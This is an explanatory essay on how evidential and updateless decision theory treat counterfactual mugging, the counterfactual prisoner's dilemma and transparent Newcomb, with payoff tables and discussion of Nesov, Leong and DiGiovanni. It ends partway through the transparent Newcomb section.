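# How evidential and updateless decision theory weigh a choice's effects in worlds already ruled out

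## The question and the concepts it needs

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Vladimir Nesov described it in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on LessWrong. Omega, a being that never lies and reliably predicts people's decisions, has tossed a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails, when Omega asks for the money. The question is whether the agent should pay.

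Judged from before the toss, an agent disposed to pay can expect

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

while an agent disposed to refuse can expect nothing. Judged after the toss, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. The payoffs are the same in both calculations, and so is Omega's skill. All that has happened in between is that the agent has learned how the coin landed.

Nesov ruled out several easy reasons to pay. An agent that knew of the deal in advance could sign a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it ever refused Omega, which would make refusing more expensive than paying. In Nesov's case, the agent learns of the deal too late to do this. The deal is also unique, so paying earns the agent no reputation and no better terms next time. Nesov also stipulated that the coin is deterministic, so that if physics does contain many branching worlds, the coin lands tails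 in practically all of them, and the agent cannot justify paying as a way to help a twin in another branch. According to LessWrong's reference entry on the case, people generally agree that an agent able to commit itself beforehand should do so, and disagree only about the agent that made no commitment. The idea is a little older than Nesov's post. A comment beneath the post points to a version by Korff, which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported in 2007.

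Another comment gives a more everyday example. While you are out, a neighbour spends $100 on your behalf on one of the last two tickets in a draw for $10,000. The ticket loses, and he asks for his money back. Some readers thought you clearly owed it to him. Others replied that you have a continuing friendship to protect, and that nobody has said he would have kept the winnings from a friend who was unwilling to repay a loss. Omega's offer differs on this second point, because the reward on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails.

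### Worlds, probabilities and policies

A possible world is a complete way things might be, detailed enough to settle everything the agent cares about. Fusco (2023) defines the two main rival decision theories using the same three elements: a set of available actions, a set of states, and a function that gives each possible world a value. Counterfactual mugging usually requires only two groups of worlds, those where the coin lands heads and those where it lands tails, which we can loosely call the heads world and the tails world.

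The prior is the agent's set of probabilities before the observation in question. Conditioning is the standard way of revising it. On observing E, the agent replaces its probability for any state S with

P(S | E) = P(S and E) / P(E).

Conditioning on evidence E sets the probability of every world where E is false to zero and scales up the rest in proportion so that they sum to one. For a fair coin, the prior probability of heads is 0.5. If the agent sees tails, the probability of heads becomes 0 / 0.5 = 0, because no world has the coin landing both ways. The heads world is then ruled out, meaning that the agent's observations show it is not the actual world.

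An act is something the agent can do at the moment of choice, such as handing over $100. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. If an agent might see either of two signals and can respond to each with either of two acts, it has four possible policies. In counterfactual mugging, the agent makes a decision only after tails, so it has two policies, paying when asked and refusing when asked. The policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, while the act of paying after tails loses $100. Much of the argument about the case concerns whether an agent should evaluate policies or acts.

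A policy's value depends on the prior. A commenter on Nesov's post illustrated this with another being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. If an agent expects to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only when p is below about 0.33. Others replied that Nesov's agent has met Omega and has no reason to think No-mega exists. That is true, but an agent that relies on this is using something it has learned, so anyone who judges policies by a prior has to say which facts the prior already includes.

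Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) distinguishes updateful from updateless agents. An updateful agent takes the act that is best according to probabilities conditioned on everything it knows when it acts. An updateless agent follows the policy that is best *ex ante*, as judged by its prior probabilities before the observation.

### How a choice can be evidence

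Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act on whose performance the expected utility, by conditional probability, is highest. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the formula in a form that needs only a list of states S₁ to Sₙ, exactly one of which obtains, and each of which, together with the act A, settles what the agent will get:

EU(A) = U(A, S₁) × P(S₁ | A) + … + U(A, Sₙ) × P(Sₙ | A).

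U is the utility of doing A in state S, and P(S | A) is the probability of S given that the agent does A. If the agent has observed E and conditions on it, each P(S | A) becomes P(S | A and E). Causal decision theory, EDT's main rival, replaces P(S | A) with the probability that S would hold if the agent were to do A, so only an act's effects can count in its favour.

The two theories part company over a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960. A transparent box holds £1,000. A blue box holds either £1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the blue box alone or take both. Last night a demon scanned the agent's brain and predicted its choice, and she put the million in the blue box only if she predicted that the agent would leave the other one. Schwarz supposes that the agent is 95% confident in the prediction, whichever way it chooses, and that utility is proportional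 to money (an assumption that holds for the rest of this section as well). Then

EU(blue box only) = 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000

EU(both boxes) = 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000.

The agent should take one box under the evidential rule. The state of the agent's brain led to both the demon's prediction and the agent's choice, so the choice is good evidence of what the demon predicted and hence of what the box contains, even though it does not affect the contents, which the demon settled the night before. The agent should take both boxes under the causal rule, since the contents would be the same either way and taking both adds £1,000.

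Schwarz also describes such a connection without a brain-scanning demon, in a prisoner's dilemma where the agent is 80% confident that its partner will choose as it does. Each prisoner serves five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves eight years. Confessing gives an expected sentence of 0.8 × 5 = 4 years, and silence gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4, so an evidential agent stays silent even though neither prisoner can influence the other. The partner and the demon's prediction are both correlated deciders, meaning agents, copies or predictions whose output is evidence about the agent's own choice or follows from the same reasoning.

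How much evidence a choice provides depends on what the agent already knows. Critics of EDT describe a gene that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and object that EDT would have people give up smoking merely to avoid evidence that they have the gene. Defenders answer that an agent who notices its own desire to smoke already has that evidence, and smoking adds nothing to it.

The same dependence produces an odd result in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the demon threatens to reveal the contents of the blue box before the choice unless the agent pays her £100,000. Once the agent has looked, the probability that the box holds a million is 1 or 0 whichever boxes the agent takes, so taking both is better by £1,000. An evidential agent can foresee that it would then take both. If the demon is as reliable as before, this forecast is evidence that the box is empty, so allowing the revelation is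 worth only about £51,000. Paying her and then taking only the blue box is worth £950,000 − £100,000 = £850,000. The agent therefore pays to avoid learning what is in the box, a consequence of EDT that Schwarz credits to Brian Skyrms (1982).

In counterfactual mugging, the agent already knows that the coin landed tails, so the probability of heads is zero whether or not it pays. Paying is still evidence that Omega would have paid out on heads, but every state in which Omega pays out now has probability zero, so the formula gives −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing. Evidential decision theory, applied after conditioning, therefore recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem but refusing Omega here. Causal decision theory also recommends refusing. Of the theories the LessWrong entry compares, only updateless decision theory gives a definite recommendation to pay when the problem occurs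 just once.

### Dominance

Some arguments about these cases try to do without probabilities. One option statewise dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible world and better in some. Choosing a dominated option looks like a plain mistake, since the agent could have done better somewhere at no cost anywhere else. Schwarz shows how the reasoning can go wrong with a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam and who writes down these utilities:

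| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 1 | −8 |
| Does not study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying is better whether the student passes or fails. But she is 90% likely to pass if she studies and 20% likely if she does not, so the expected utilities are 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying. Comparing the options separately for passing and failing treats the result as fixed, when its probability depends on her choice. Dominance is a good reason to choose an option only when the states are independent of the options.

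Independent in what sense? Here the theories divide again, and each side accuses the other of the student's error. Newcomb's problem allows two descriptions of the states:

| | Blue box full | Blue box empty | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue box only | £1,000,000 | £0 | £1,000,000 | £0 |
| Both boxes | £1,001,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,001,000 |

Taking both boxes dominates in the two columns for the box's contents. Causal decision theorists accept that comparison because the choice has no causal influence on what is in the box. They add that a friend who could see inside would advise taking both, whatever she saw. For evidential decision theorists, the contents are not independent of the choice, since the probability that the box is full is 0.95 if the agent takes only that box and 0.05 if the agent takes both. The prediction is 95% likely to be accurate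 either way, but neither option dominates in the columns for whether it is accurate.

Counterfactual mugging takes this particular quarrel away. The coin is fair whatever the agent is disposed to do, so heads and tails are independent of the policy in both senses:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on request | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse on request | $0 | $0 |

Neither policy dominates, because paying is better on heads and refusing is better on tails. If the agent instead compares its two available acts after seeing tails, it excludes the heads column, and refusing is then better in every remaining world. Dominance therefore favours refusal only for someone who has already decided to exclude the heads column. The parties disagree about whether to exclude it, so an appeal to dominance cannot settle this case.

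### Two ways a choice can bear on a ruled-out world

In counterfactual mugging, the agent pays in the tails world, and all of the benefit comes in the heads world. Abram Demski, in *Two types of updatelessness*, calls problems like this mixed-upside. The gain goes to other possible selves that the deciding agent "does not even believe in any more", and whether there is a gain overall depends entirely on the prior. Demski contrasts these with all-upside problems, in which the agent that makes the decision also collects the gain. Newcomb's problem is all-upside, since the agent that takes only the blue box gets the million. Demski points out that a decision theory can secure the all-upside gains without the mixed-upside ones, and suspects that the two may call for different mechanisms.

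A ruled-out world can also matter when no benefit occurs there. In the symmetric variant of counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and the amount it pays an agent who sees tails depends on what it predicted the agent would have done on heads. Any payment is made in the actual world, so the agent can care about it without giving the heads world any weight. But the agent must judge how closely its choice on tails is tied to the choice it would have made on heads, because the payment depends on the predicted heads choice and the agent can make only the tails choice.

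Updateful and updateless decision theory disagree about whether an agent should still consider how its choice bears on a world after learning that the world is not the actual one, and if so, how much weight to give those effects. A choice can bear on such a world through benefits that would occur there or through choices the agent would have made there.

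## A case where always paying beats always refusing in every world

The symmetric variant is usually called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. LessWrong's entry on counterfactual mugging credits it to Chris Leong, who published it in December 2019, and to the LessWrong user Cousin_it, who thought of it independently. Omega tosses a coin out of the agent's sight, tells the agent how it landed and asks for $100. It then pays the agent $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would have paid if the coin had landed the other way and Omega had said so. Omega predicts this before the agent decides, and its predictions are never wrong. Both payments happen in the actual world.

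Cousin_it thought the case showed something about rationality, because an agent that cares about its counterfactual selves gets $9,900 however the coin lands, while an agent that doesn't care gets nothing. Cousin_it could not think of a case in which the uncaring agent was certain to end up with more.

### Four policies

The agent might see heads or tails and can pay or refuse in either case, so it has four policies. The last column gives each policy's expected value under the prior for a fair coin.

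| Policy | Heads world | Tails world | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that pays only on heads loses $100 and receives nothing if the coin lands heads, because Omega foresees that it would have refused on tails. If the coin lands tails, it keeps its $100 and collects $10,000, because Omega foresees that it would have paid on heads. Paying only on tails has the same payoffs as paying in counterfactual mugging. The new case is in effect two counterfactual muggings at once, one with the payment on heads and the other with the payment on tails. An agent that pays in both is $9,900 better off in every world than one that always refuses.

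The name comes from treating the agent that sees heads and the agent that sees tails as two players. Each player does best by refusing while the other pays ($10,000). Both paying is next best ($9,900), then both refusing ($0), and paying alone is worst (−$100). The outcomes of an ordinary prisoner's dilemma have the same order, with silence in place of paying and confession in place of refusing.

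As in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, there is a dominance argument for refusing. An agent that has seen heads can treat what it would have done on tails as fixed. Refusing now brings $10,000 instead of $9,900 if it would have paid on tails, and $0 instead of −$100 if it would have refused. Refusing is better by $100 either way, and the same argument applies to an agent that has seen tails. An agent that follows the argument however the coin lands will therefore always refuse.

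Comparing whole policies leads to the opposite conclusion. Paying on both is better than refusing on both by $9,900 in both the heads world and the tails world, so it statewise dominates. The dominance argument about acts leads to refusing on both, which is the only dominated policy in the table.

The dominance of always paying over always refusing does not yet show that the agent should always pay. Paying on heads only is $100 better than always paying if the coin lands tails, and paying on tails only is $100 better if it lands heads. Dominance rules out only always refusing, and there are two ways to choose among the other three policies.

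One way is to compare the policies' expected values under the prior. For a fair coin, paying on both sides is worth $9,900 and each mixed policy is worth $4,950. If heads has probability h, paying on heads only is worth $10,000 − $10,100 × h, which exceeds $9,900 only when h is below 1/101, or just under 1%. Paying on both sides is the best policy for any coin whose less likely side has a probability of at least 1/101. For a more lopsided coin, the agent would do slightly better to pay only on the unlikely side.

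The other way is to suppose that the agent will do the same thing whichever side it sees. The two mixed rows then drop out, and the agent compares $9,900 with $0.

Someone who argued with Leong about the case defended one of the mixed rows, saying that an agent that hears "heads" can refuse and still collect the full $10,000 if it is the kind of agent that would have paid on tails. Leong answered that an agent that refuses because it has updated on heads would also refuse after updating on tails, so it would get nothing. This seems right for any agent that refuses because it knows how the coin landed and that refusing saves $100, since it would have had an equally good reason to refuse on the other side. An agent could simply have a rule of paying only on tails, but it would then lose $100 half the time, and nothing about the case favours that rule over paying only on heads. Leong's opponent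 also asked why anyone should assume that the agent settles on a single policy at the start and keeps to it. The table doesn't settle this, because it gives the results of having each policy, while an agent that has just heard "heads" has only an act to choose.

A commenter on Leong's post noticed another way to get $10,000 every time. Suppose that physics determines how the coin falls, and that Omega predicts what the agent would have done by crudely constructing the other outcome, so that the coin visibly moves in a way no real coin could. An agent that knew this and watched closely could pay only when it saw the impossible motion, and keep its money whenever the coin behaved normally. The coin therefore has to land out of sight, so that the agent has the same evidence in the actual world as it would have in a prediction of that world.

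### Leong's conclusion and Principle F

Leong concluded that we should evaluate policies rather than individual acts. The agent on heads and its counterfactual self on tails have seen different things, so he thought their choices are not tied together as those of two exact copies are. One could pay while the other refused, and the actual agent cannot persuade a selfish counterfactual self to choose differently. An agent that considers one act at a time will therefore refuse on each side and get nothing, and only an agent that considers the two choices as a single policy will get the $9,900. Leong also considered an intermediate view that evaluates acts except in cases like this one, but he thought the exception would be unprincipled.

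He then argued that an agent evaluating policies has to judge them from before the toss. It makes little sense to work out after seeing tails what one should have done on heads, because by then the decision can no longer affect any prediction. From before the toss, he argued, the coin's symmetry makes paying in the original counterfactual mugging the natural choice, at least for an agent with a reasonable attitude to risk.

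In the discussion of the post, Leong tried to state the assumption behind refusing more exactly, and called it Principle F. Under this principle, any fact F that the agent knows about the world before it decides must be true in every counterfactual situation it considers when comparing its options. In counterfactual mugging, Principle F excludes every situation in which the coin landed heads, so refusing is best.

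Principle F gives less guidance in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. An agent that has seen heads considers only situations in which the coin landed heads, but it also needs to know whether Omega predicted that it would have paid on tails. It has not observed this, so Principle F does not settle the question. Leong treated the choice on tails as independent of the choice on heads. Refusing is then better by $100, and an agent that reasons this way ends up with $0 in both worlds. If the two choices are linked, however, an agent can follow Principle F and still pay. Leong acknowledged that Principle F leads to refusal only with an added principle of independence.

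Leong argued for independence on the grounds that an agent should set aside what it knows about how it makes decisions. An agent that knew it would maximise utility could usually rule out every option except one, and would have nothing left to compare. So the agent should be able to imagine itself paying on heads and refusing on tails, even if it would not in fact do this. But this argument does not establish independence. An agent must be uncertain which option it will take in order to deliberate, but it can still know that it would take the same option on heads as on tails. Similarly, someone who types the same long sum into two calculators can know that the answers will match without knowing what they will be.

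One commenter also rejected Principle F as a general rule because some known facts depend on the decision. In the commenter's example, Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds a man stranded in the desert and takes him to town only if the driver foresees that the man will pay on arrival. Once in town, the man knows that he was rescued, and if he holds that fact fixed, he should keep his money. But if the driver predicts perfectly, no consistent world contains both a rescue and a refusal to pay, so the commenter thought that the man should not hold the rescue fixed. In counterfactual mugging, however, a world where the coin lands tails and the agent refuses is consistent. One can therefore give up Principle F for the hitchhiker and still refuse Omega's request in counterfactual mugging.

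### An agent that updates and still pays

The same commenter objected more directly to Leong's conclusion, arguing that an agent can consistently pay in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma and refuse in counterfactual mugging. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, the agent can pay to get $10,000 in the actual world, even if it doesn't care about its counterfactual self at all. It knows that Omega has predicted what it would do if the coin had landed the other way, and that this behaviour is strongly correlated with what it is about to do. In counterfactual mugging, the only reason to pay is to benefit the counterfactual self.

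The commenter put the point in terms of "logical causation", on which an agent's choice settles the output of every process that runs the same reasoning. Evidential decision theory needs only the correlation. Suppose that the agent has seen heads and conditioned on it, so that the tails world has probability zero. Let p be the probability that the agent would have paid on tails, given that it pays now, and let q be the probability that it would have paid on tails, given that it refuses now. Because Omega is never wrong, p and q are also the probabilities that it made the favourable prediction, which is an event in the heads world. Then

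EU(pay) = −100 + 10,000 × p

EU(refuse) = 10,000 × q.

Paying has the higher expected utility when 10,000 × (p − q) is greater than 100, that is, when

p − q > 0.01.

This is a very weak condition. Suppose the agent is only 60% confident that it would have made the same choice on the other side, whichever choice that is. Then p is 0.6 and q is 0.4, so paying is worth $5,900 and refusing is worth $4,000. At 51% confidence, paying is still ahead by $100, and the two are equal at 50.5%.

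Omega can also be an imperfect predictor. If its prediction is correct with probability r whatever the agent would do, the condition becomes (2r − 1) × (p − q) > 0.01. If Omega is right 90% of the time, p − q must exceed 0.0125.

A causal decision theorist who has seen heads will refuse, because they treat the prediction as already settled. An evidential agent that regards its two choices as unrelated will also refuse, since p and q are then equal. LessWrong's entry describes the updateful agent as receiving nothing however the coin lands, which is true of these agents but not of an updateful evidential agent that sees even a modest link between its choices. Another commenter pointed this out to Leong, who agreed that he should have been more careful about which theories he was comparing.

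Whether such a link exists depends on the agent. When Cousin_it first described the case, someone replied that an evidential agent would pay because it is so strongly correlated with its counterfactual copy. The response was that the copy has seen heads instead of tails, or the reverse, so their actions are not necessarily linked. That is true, but evidential decision theory requires only that p and q differ by more than one percentage point.

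The closest comparison is the psychological twin prisoner's dilemma. Heighn's *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma* describes an agent and her twin who decide in separate rooms and know that they reason the same way. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. By the same calculation as before, an evidential agent cooperates if doing so raises the probability that her twin cooperates by more than 0.001. The commenter who objected to Leong suggested painting the walls of one room green and the walls of the other blue. The twins would then see different colours, but nobody would expect this to change how they decide. If the coin's result matters no more to the agent's reasoning than the wall colour does to the twins', the agent's choices after heads and after tails are linked in the same way as the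 twins' choices.

The usual argument for defecting in a prisoner's dilemma rests on the sure-thing principle, which says that if you would choose an option whether you learned that an event had happened or that it had not, you should choose it without knowing which. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that this use of the principle ignores the correlation between the players' decisions, and credits Richard Jeffrey and Judea Pearl with showing that the principle holds only under certain conditions. The same objection applies to the argument for refusing Omega that considers each side separately. If the probability of the other choice really does vary with this one, considering the sides separately is the same mistake the student made by comparing studying with not studying separately for passing and failing.

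That proviso is a claim about what the agent should believe. Bonanno's *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* opens with the followers of the radio preacher Harold Camping, some of whom quit their jobs and sold their homes because they believed that the Rapture would take place on May 21, 2011. Their choices made some sense given that belief, but the belief was wrong. Whether the belief is reasonable is also the question for a player who cooperates because she believes that the other player will do as she does. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, that belief looks easier to defend than it does for strangers, since both choices would come from one agent with the same values and payoffs.

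An agent can have good reason to think that its choices match and still find that p and q are equal. Suppose it worked out an hour ago what it would do on each side, and is now certain that it would have paid on tails. Refusing on heads gives it no evidence against this, so p and q are both 1 and the evidential rule favours refusing. But if the agent would reason this way on heads, it would presumably do so on tails too, so it was wrong to be certain that it would have paid. The argument for paying therefore works best for an agent that has not yet settled what it will do but is fairly sure that it would do the same on either side.

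Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory is another example of a theory whose agent can update and still pay. It treats a choice as the output of a computation that may also determine what other agents and predictors do. A LessWrong commenter proposed a game in which Omega tosses a coin and asks the agent to cooperate with or defect against the version of itself that saw the coin land the other way. One reader first thought that timeless decision theory would defect, for the same reason that it refuses in counterfactual mugging. The reader withdrew this claim after another replied that the theory's output also determines how the counterfactual agent acts, and therefore what Omega actually predicted.

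Leong observed that the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma is an all-upside problem in the terms of *two types of updatelessness*. In the comments on that post, Demski describes all-upside problems as ones where the agent faces no trade-offs and only has to recognise the better strategy. This is true here if the only options are paying on both sides and refusing on both. If the agent can also pay on one side and refuse on the other, paying on both gives up $100 in one world to gain $10,000 in the other, which is a trade-off, though an extremely favourable one.

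### Leong's concession and the $200 repair

Leong first responded to the objection by conceding that paying in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma does not necessarily commit an agent to paying in counterfactual mugging. He still thought the case refuted the principle that an agent should consider only the branches of reality consistent with what it knows. If so, it would remove what he regarded as the strongest objection to paying in counterfactual mugging, though it would not be a complete argument for paying.

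After more thought, Leong also conceded that an agent might well understand its own decision-making well enough to know that it would act the same way on heads and tails, without knowing in advance which way. For such an agent, he agreed, Omega's prediction depends on the choice it is making, and paying brings the $10,000. As a repair, he proposed that Omega ask for $100 on heads and $200 on tails. An agent that decides consistently and pays $100 on heads need not pay $200 on tails, so its choice on one side no longer settles its choice on the other. Leong suspected that the agent would then have to consider whole strategies after all.

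The repaired case has these payoffs:

| Policy | Heads world | Tails world |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,800 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$200 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 |

Paying on both still dominates refusing on both. For an updateful evidential agent, the threshold for paying is still 0.01 on heads but rises to 0.02 on tails, because the agent must now give up $200 for a chance at $10,000. So the repair succeeds only against an agent that sees almost no link between the two choices. The agent can no longer automatically infer one choice from the other, but the evidential argument never required the inference to be automatic. Anyone who thinks $10,000 is worth paying $100 for here will very probably think it is worth paying $200 for, for the same reasons.

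Suppose now that the two amounts differ more, with Omega asking for $100 on heads and $9,000 on tails. Paying on both brings $9,900 on heads and $1,000 on tails, so it still dominates refusing on both. But the threshold on tails is now 0.9. If an agent's p − q would be 0.5 on tails, paying there raises its expected reward by $5,000 and costs $9,000, so it refuses. If it can foresee this refusal when it sees heads, then p and q are both zero on heads, and it won't pay even $100. It gets nothing in either world, although paying on both would have left it better off in each. This is the kind of case Leong was looking for, and here the updateful evidential agent ends up with less money in the actual world because it considers one act at a time.

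Even so, this does not bring the agent any closer to paying in counterfactual mugging. If Omega asks for c dollars on one side of the coin and offers a reward of B dollars there, an updateful evidential agent pays when p − q is greater than c/B. Counterfactual mugging is the case where Omega asks for nothing on heads and offers no reward on tails. As the reward on tails shrinks towards $100, the agent needs a nearly perfect link in order to pay. Below $100, no link is strong enough, and paying on both sides no longer dominates refusing on both, because an agent that pays would be worse off on tails. The dominance argument and the evidential argument for a perfectly linked agent therefore both stop applying well before the reward reaches zero. An argument for paying when the reward is below $100 has to weigh the benefit in the heads world against the loss in the tails world, which requires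 the prior.

Leong later described a version that uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. The other outcome is then logically impossible, but the payoffs and thresholds are the same.

### One dollar against a million

Leong returned to the case in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026). A post by Ihor Kendiukhov had quoted Scott Garrabrant, who holds that every argument for maximising expected utility assumes that agents stop caring about possible worlds in which they observed something different. Leong wanted an example in which agents who stop caring about those worlds are clearly worse off for it. He also thought that the original version had been less helpful than he hoped, because it was only a symmetric counterfactual mugging.

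In the refined version, Omega tosses a coin, predicts what the agent would choose if the coin had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then explains the whole arrangement to the agent, including how the coin landed, and asks for $1. After the agent decides, Omega opens the envelope. If it predicted that the agent would not have paid, Omega inflicts $1,000,000 of damage on the agent.

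| Policy | Heads world | Tails world |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | −$1 | −$1 |
| Pay on heads only | −$1,000,001 | $0 |
| Pay on tails only | $0 | −$1,000,001 |
| Refuse on both | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |

Leong compares refusing to pay with pressing a button that destroys enormous value in the other world to save a trivial amount in this one. An agent that does not care about the other world will press it. Since it would press the button in either world, it ends up $1,000,000 poorer however the coin lands.

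With p and q defined as before, an updateful evidential agent compares

EU(pay) = −1 − 1,000,000 × (1 − p)

EU(refuse) = −1,000,000 × (1 − q),

and pays when p − q is greater than 0.000001, or one in a million. Leong's new payoffs make refusing look much worse, but they also make it much easier for an updateful evidential agent to pay. It would have to be almost completely certain that its two choices were unrelated before it kept its dollar. The refined case is therefore a more vivid problem for a causal decision theorist than the original, and a weaker one for someone who updates and follows the evidential rule.

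The button also shows why we can't infer an agent's reasoning from the fact that it pays in this case. On heads, paying prevents damage in the tails world, because Omega's prediction there is about what the agent does on heads. Paying is also evidence that the agent would have paid on tails, and so that it will escape damage in the actual world. An agent might pay for either reason, and either way it would lose the same dollar and avoid the same million. In counterfactual mugging, only the first reason is available.

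One reader pointed out that the original version resembles a bribe and the refined one extortion, and that an agent might reasonably refuse to give in to threats so as not to attract more. The reply was to assume that nobody will ever know, that the agent cannot deter Omega, and that Omega will never do anything like this again. Another reader worried about an agent whose strategy depends on predicting Omega while Omega is predicting the agent, because the two calculations might never finish. Giving the agent a time limit would avoid this, but the reader answered that the question would then be about how an imperfect reasoner should behave. The payoffs make this worry less pressing, because if an evidential agent would certainly do the same on either side, paying is worthwhile even when the predictor's accuracy is only one in a million better than chance.

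The most persistent objector denied that the other self could make any difference. He argued that because the coin landed as it did, the self who saw the other side does not exist, so Omega never asked that self for anything and that self never refused. He concluded that every route by which he might be punished "goes through my non-existent alter", so he would keep his dollar and come to no harm.

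This objection would be reasonable in counterfactual mugging, where the money really is in a world that the agent has ruled out, but in the refined case it leaves out the envelope. Another reader replied that the prediction inside is a fact about the actual world that the agent doesn't know. The agent's way of deciding causes both the prediction and its present choice, so the two are highly correlated even though neither causes the other. Since the objector had just said he would refuse, Omega would have foreseen that he would also have refused on the other side, and he would be wrong to expect to escape the damage. Leong admitted that he had probably added to the confusion by editing the wording during the discussion, and he added a numbered list of events to clarify their order.

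To accept the reply, the objector needs only to draw the right conclusion about a sealed envelope in his own world, which any updateful agent can do. He does not need to believe in the other self or give the other world any weight. A causal decision theorist can draw the same conclusion and still keep the dollar. She will agree that someone who reasons as she does should expect to lose a million dollars. But Omega sealed the envelope before she was asked, so paying would leave her a dollar worse off whichever prediction it contains.

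## The updateful position: a ruled-out world has no weight

An agent that gives no weight to worlds it has ruled out can still pay in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, but it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* gives reasons for choosing this way. DiGiovanni argues that an agent should consider how likely the actual world is to be a heads world or a tails world, and what its choice influences there, including through correlated deciders. Once the agent has seen tails, it has no chance of being in a heads world. That world "simply doesn't exist", even though heads and tails had equal weight before the toss.

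Omega could therefore raise the reward on heads to $10 billion without changing an updateful agent's choice. People usually treat bad news this way. Someone who buys a lottery ticket at very good odds and then sees that it has lost stops counting a share of the prize among her savings. An updateful agent sees Omega's coin the same way, as a bet on heads that was worth having but lost.

Someone who pays Omega can agree that the heads world doesn't exist and still think she should follow the best policy. The argument for refusing therefore needs the further premise that only outcomes which might still be actual can give the agent a reason to act. DiGiovanni doesn't derive this premise from anything more basic. In the comments on his post, he counts the irrelevance of impossible outcomes among EDT's attractions, and he finds it intuitively compelling to maximise expected value by one's updated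 beliefs. He accepts that he can't call someone "wrong" for holding, as a basic principle, that decisions should be best *ex ante*, but he sees no motive for deciding from that earlier viewpoint after updating.

### Committing beforehand, or already being in the problem

An updateful agent sometimes pays Omega. EDT compares the available acts, and making a commitment is an act. If the agent hears about the deal before the toss, it has no outcome to condition on yet, and binding itself to pay has an expected value of $4,950, so it should bind itself. If it first hears of the deal after the coin lands tails, it can only pay or refuse, and under the same updateful rule it should refuse. DiGiovanni describes this second agent as "born into" the problem.

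According to DiGiovanni, an agent can bind itself to act against its later beliefs and still really hold those beliefs. He argues that an agent uses its beliefs whenever it has a decision to make, and an agent that has bound itself has no decision left. He later added that Brian Hedden had already defended a similar approach called "time-slice rationality", the view that what is rational for a person to do depends on her state of mind at the time and not on her earlier plans.

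One commenter worried that an agent has a reason to make itself updateless in general if it expects to disagree with its future self and can't yet say exactly what that self should do. If most agents did this, agents that no longer update would make nearly all later decisions, which would be strange if updating were correct. DiGiovanni replied that those agents would refrain from updating because their predecessors had bound them, and no predecessor has bound him. He also pointed out that an agent that makes itself updateless today uses today's prior, which is already conditioned on everything it has learned so far.

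The commenter then imagined a person who resolves to judge policies by today's prior if he ever decides that updatelessness is right. If he does, he might think that he would have made the same resolution at fifteen had he known about the idea, and wonder why he shouldn't act as though he had. DiGiovanni thought that acting that way would correct a mistake only from the viewpoint of a hypothetical earlier self, a viewpoint he doesn't occupy. Another reader asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have had the power to bind their later choices.

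On this view, the right act can differ for two agents with the same values and the same evidence about the coin, because only one of them signed an agreement. The same is true in cases without Omega. For example, whether someone owes rent depends on whether she signed a lease, not on whether she would have signed one.

### Transparent Newcomb

In counterfactual mugging, refusing seems fairly easy to accept, because the agent that refuses keeps its $100. Updating costs the agent more in transparent Newcomb, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes. One box contains $1,000. In the version in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), the other contains $1,000,000 if and only if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box upon seeing the million.

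Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, traces the case to Gibbard and Harper's paper on two kinds of expected utility, first published in 1978. In their variant, the subject takes the opaque box, learns what it contains, and then decides whether to take the other $1,000 as well. Greene notes that in some older discussions, Broome, Gauthier and Parfit use "transparent" to mean that others can predict the agent, not that the agent can see into the boxes.

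Suppose the predictor is right 95% of the time and the agent sees the million. Taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000, so an updateful evidential agent takes both, as a causal decision theorist would. But the predictor usually predicts this. The table compares two policies, each of which takes both boxes when the million is missing.

| Policy on seeing the million | Payoff if it is there | Payoff if it is missing | Chance that it is there | Expected value |
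|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | 95% | $950,050 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | 5% | $51,000 |

Taking both boxes is at least as good as taking one in each payoff column, but it is far worse on average because an agent with that policy rarely sees a full box.

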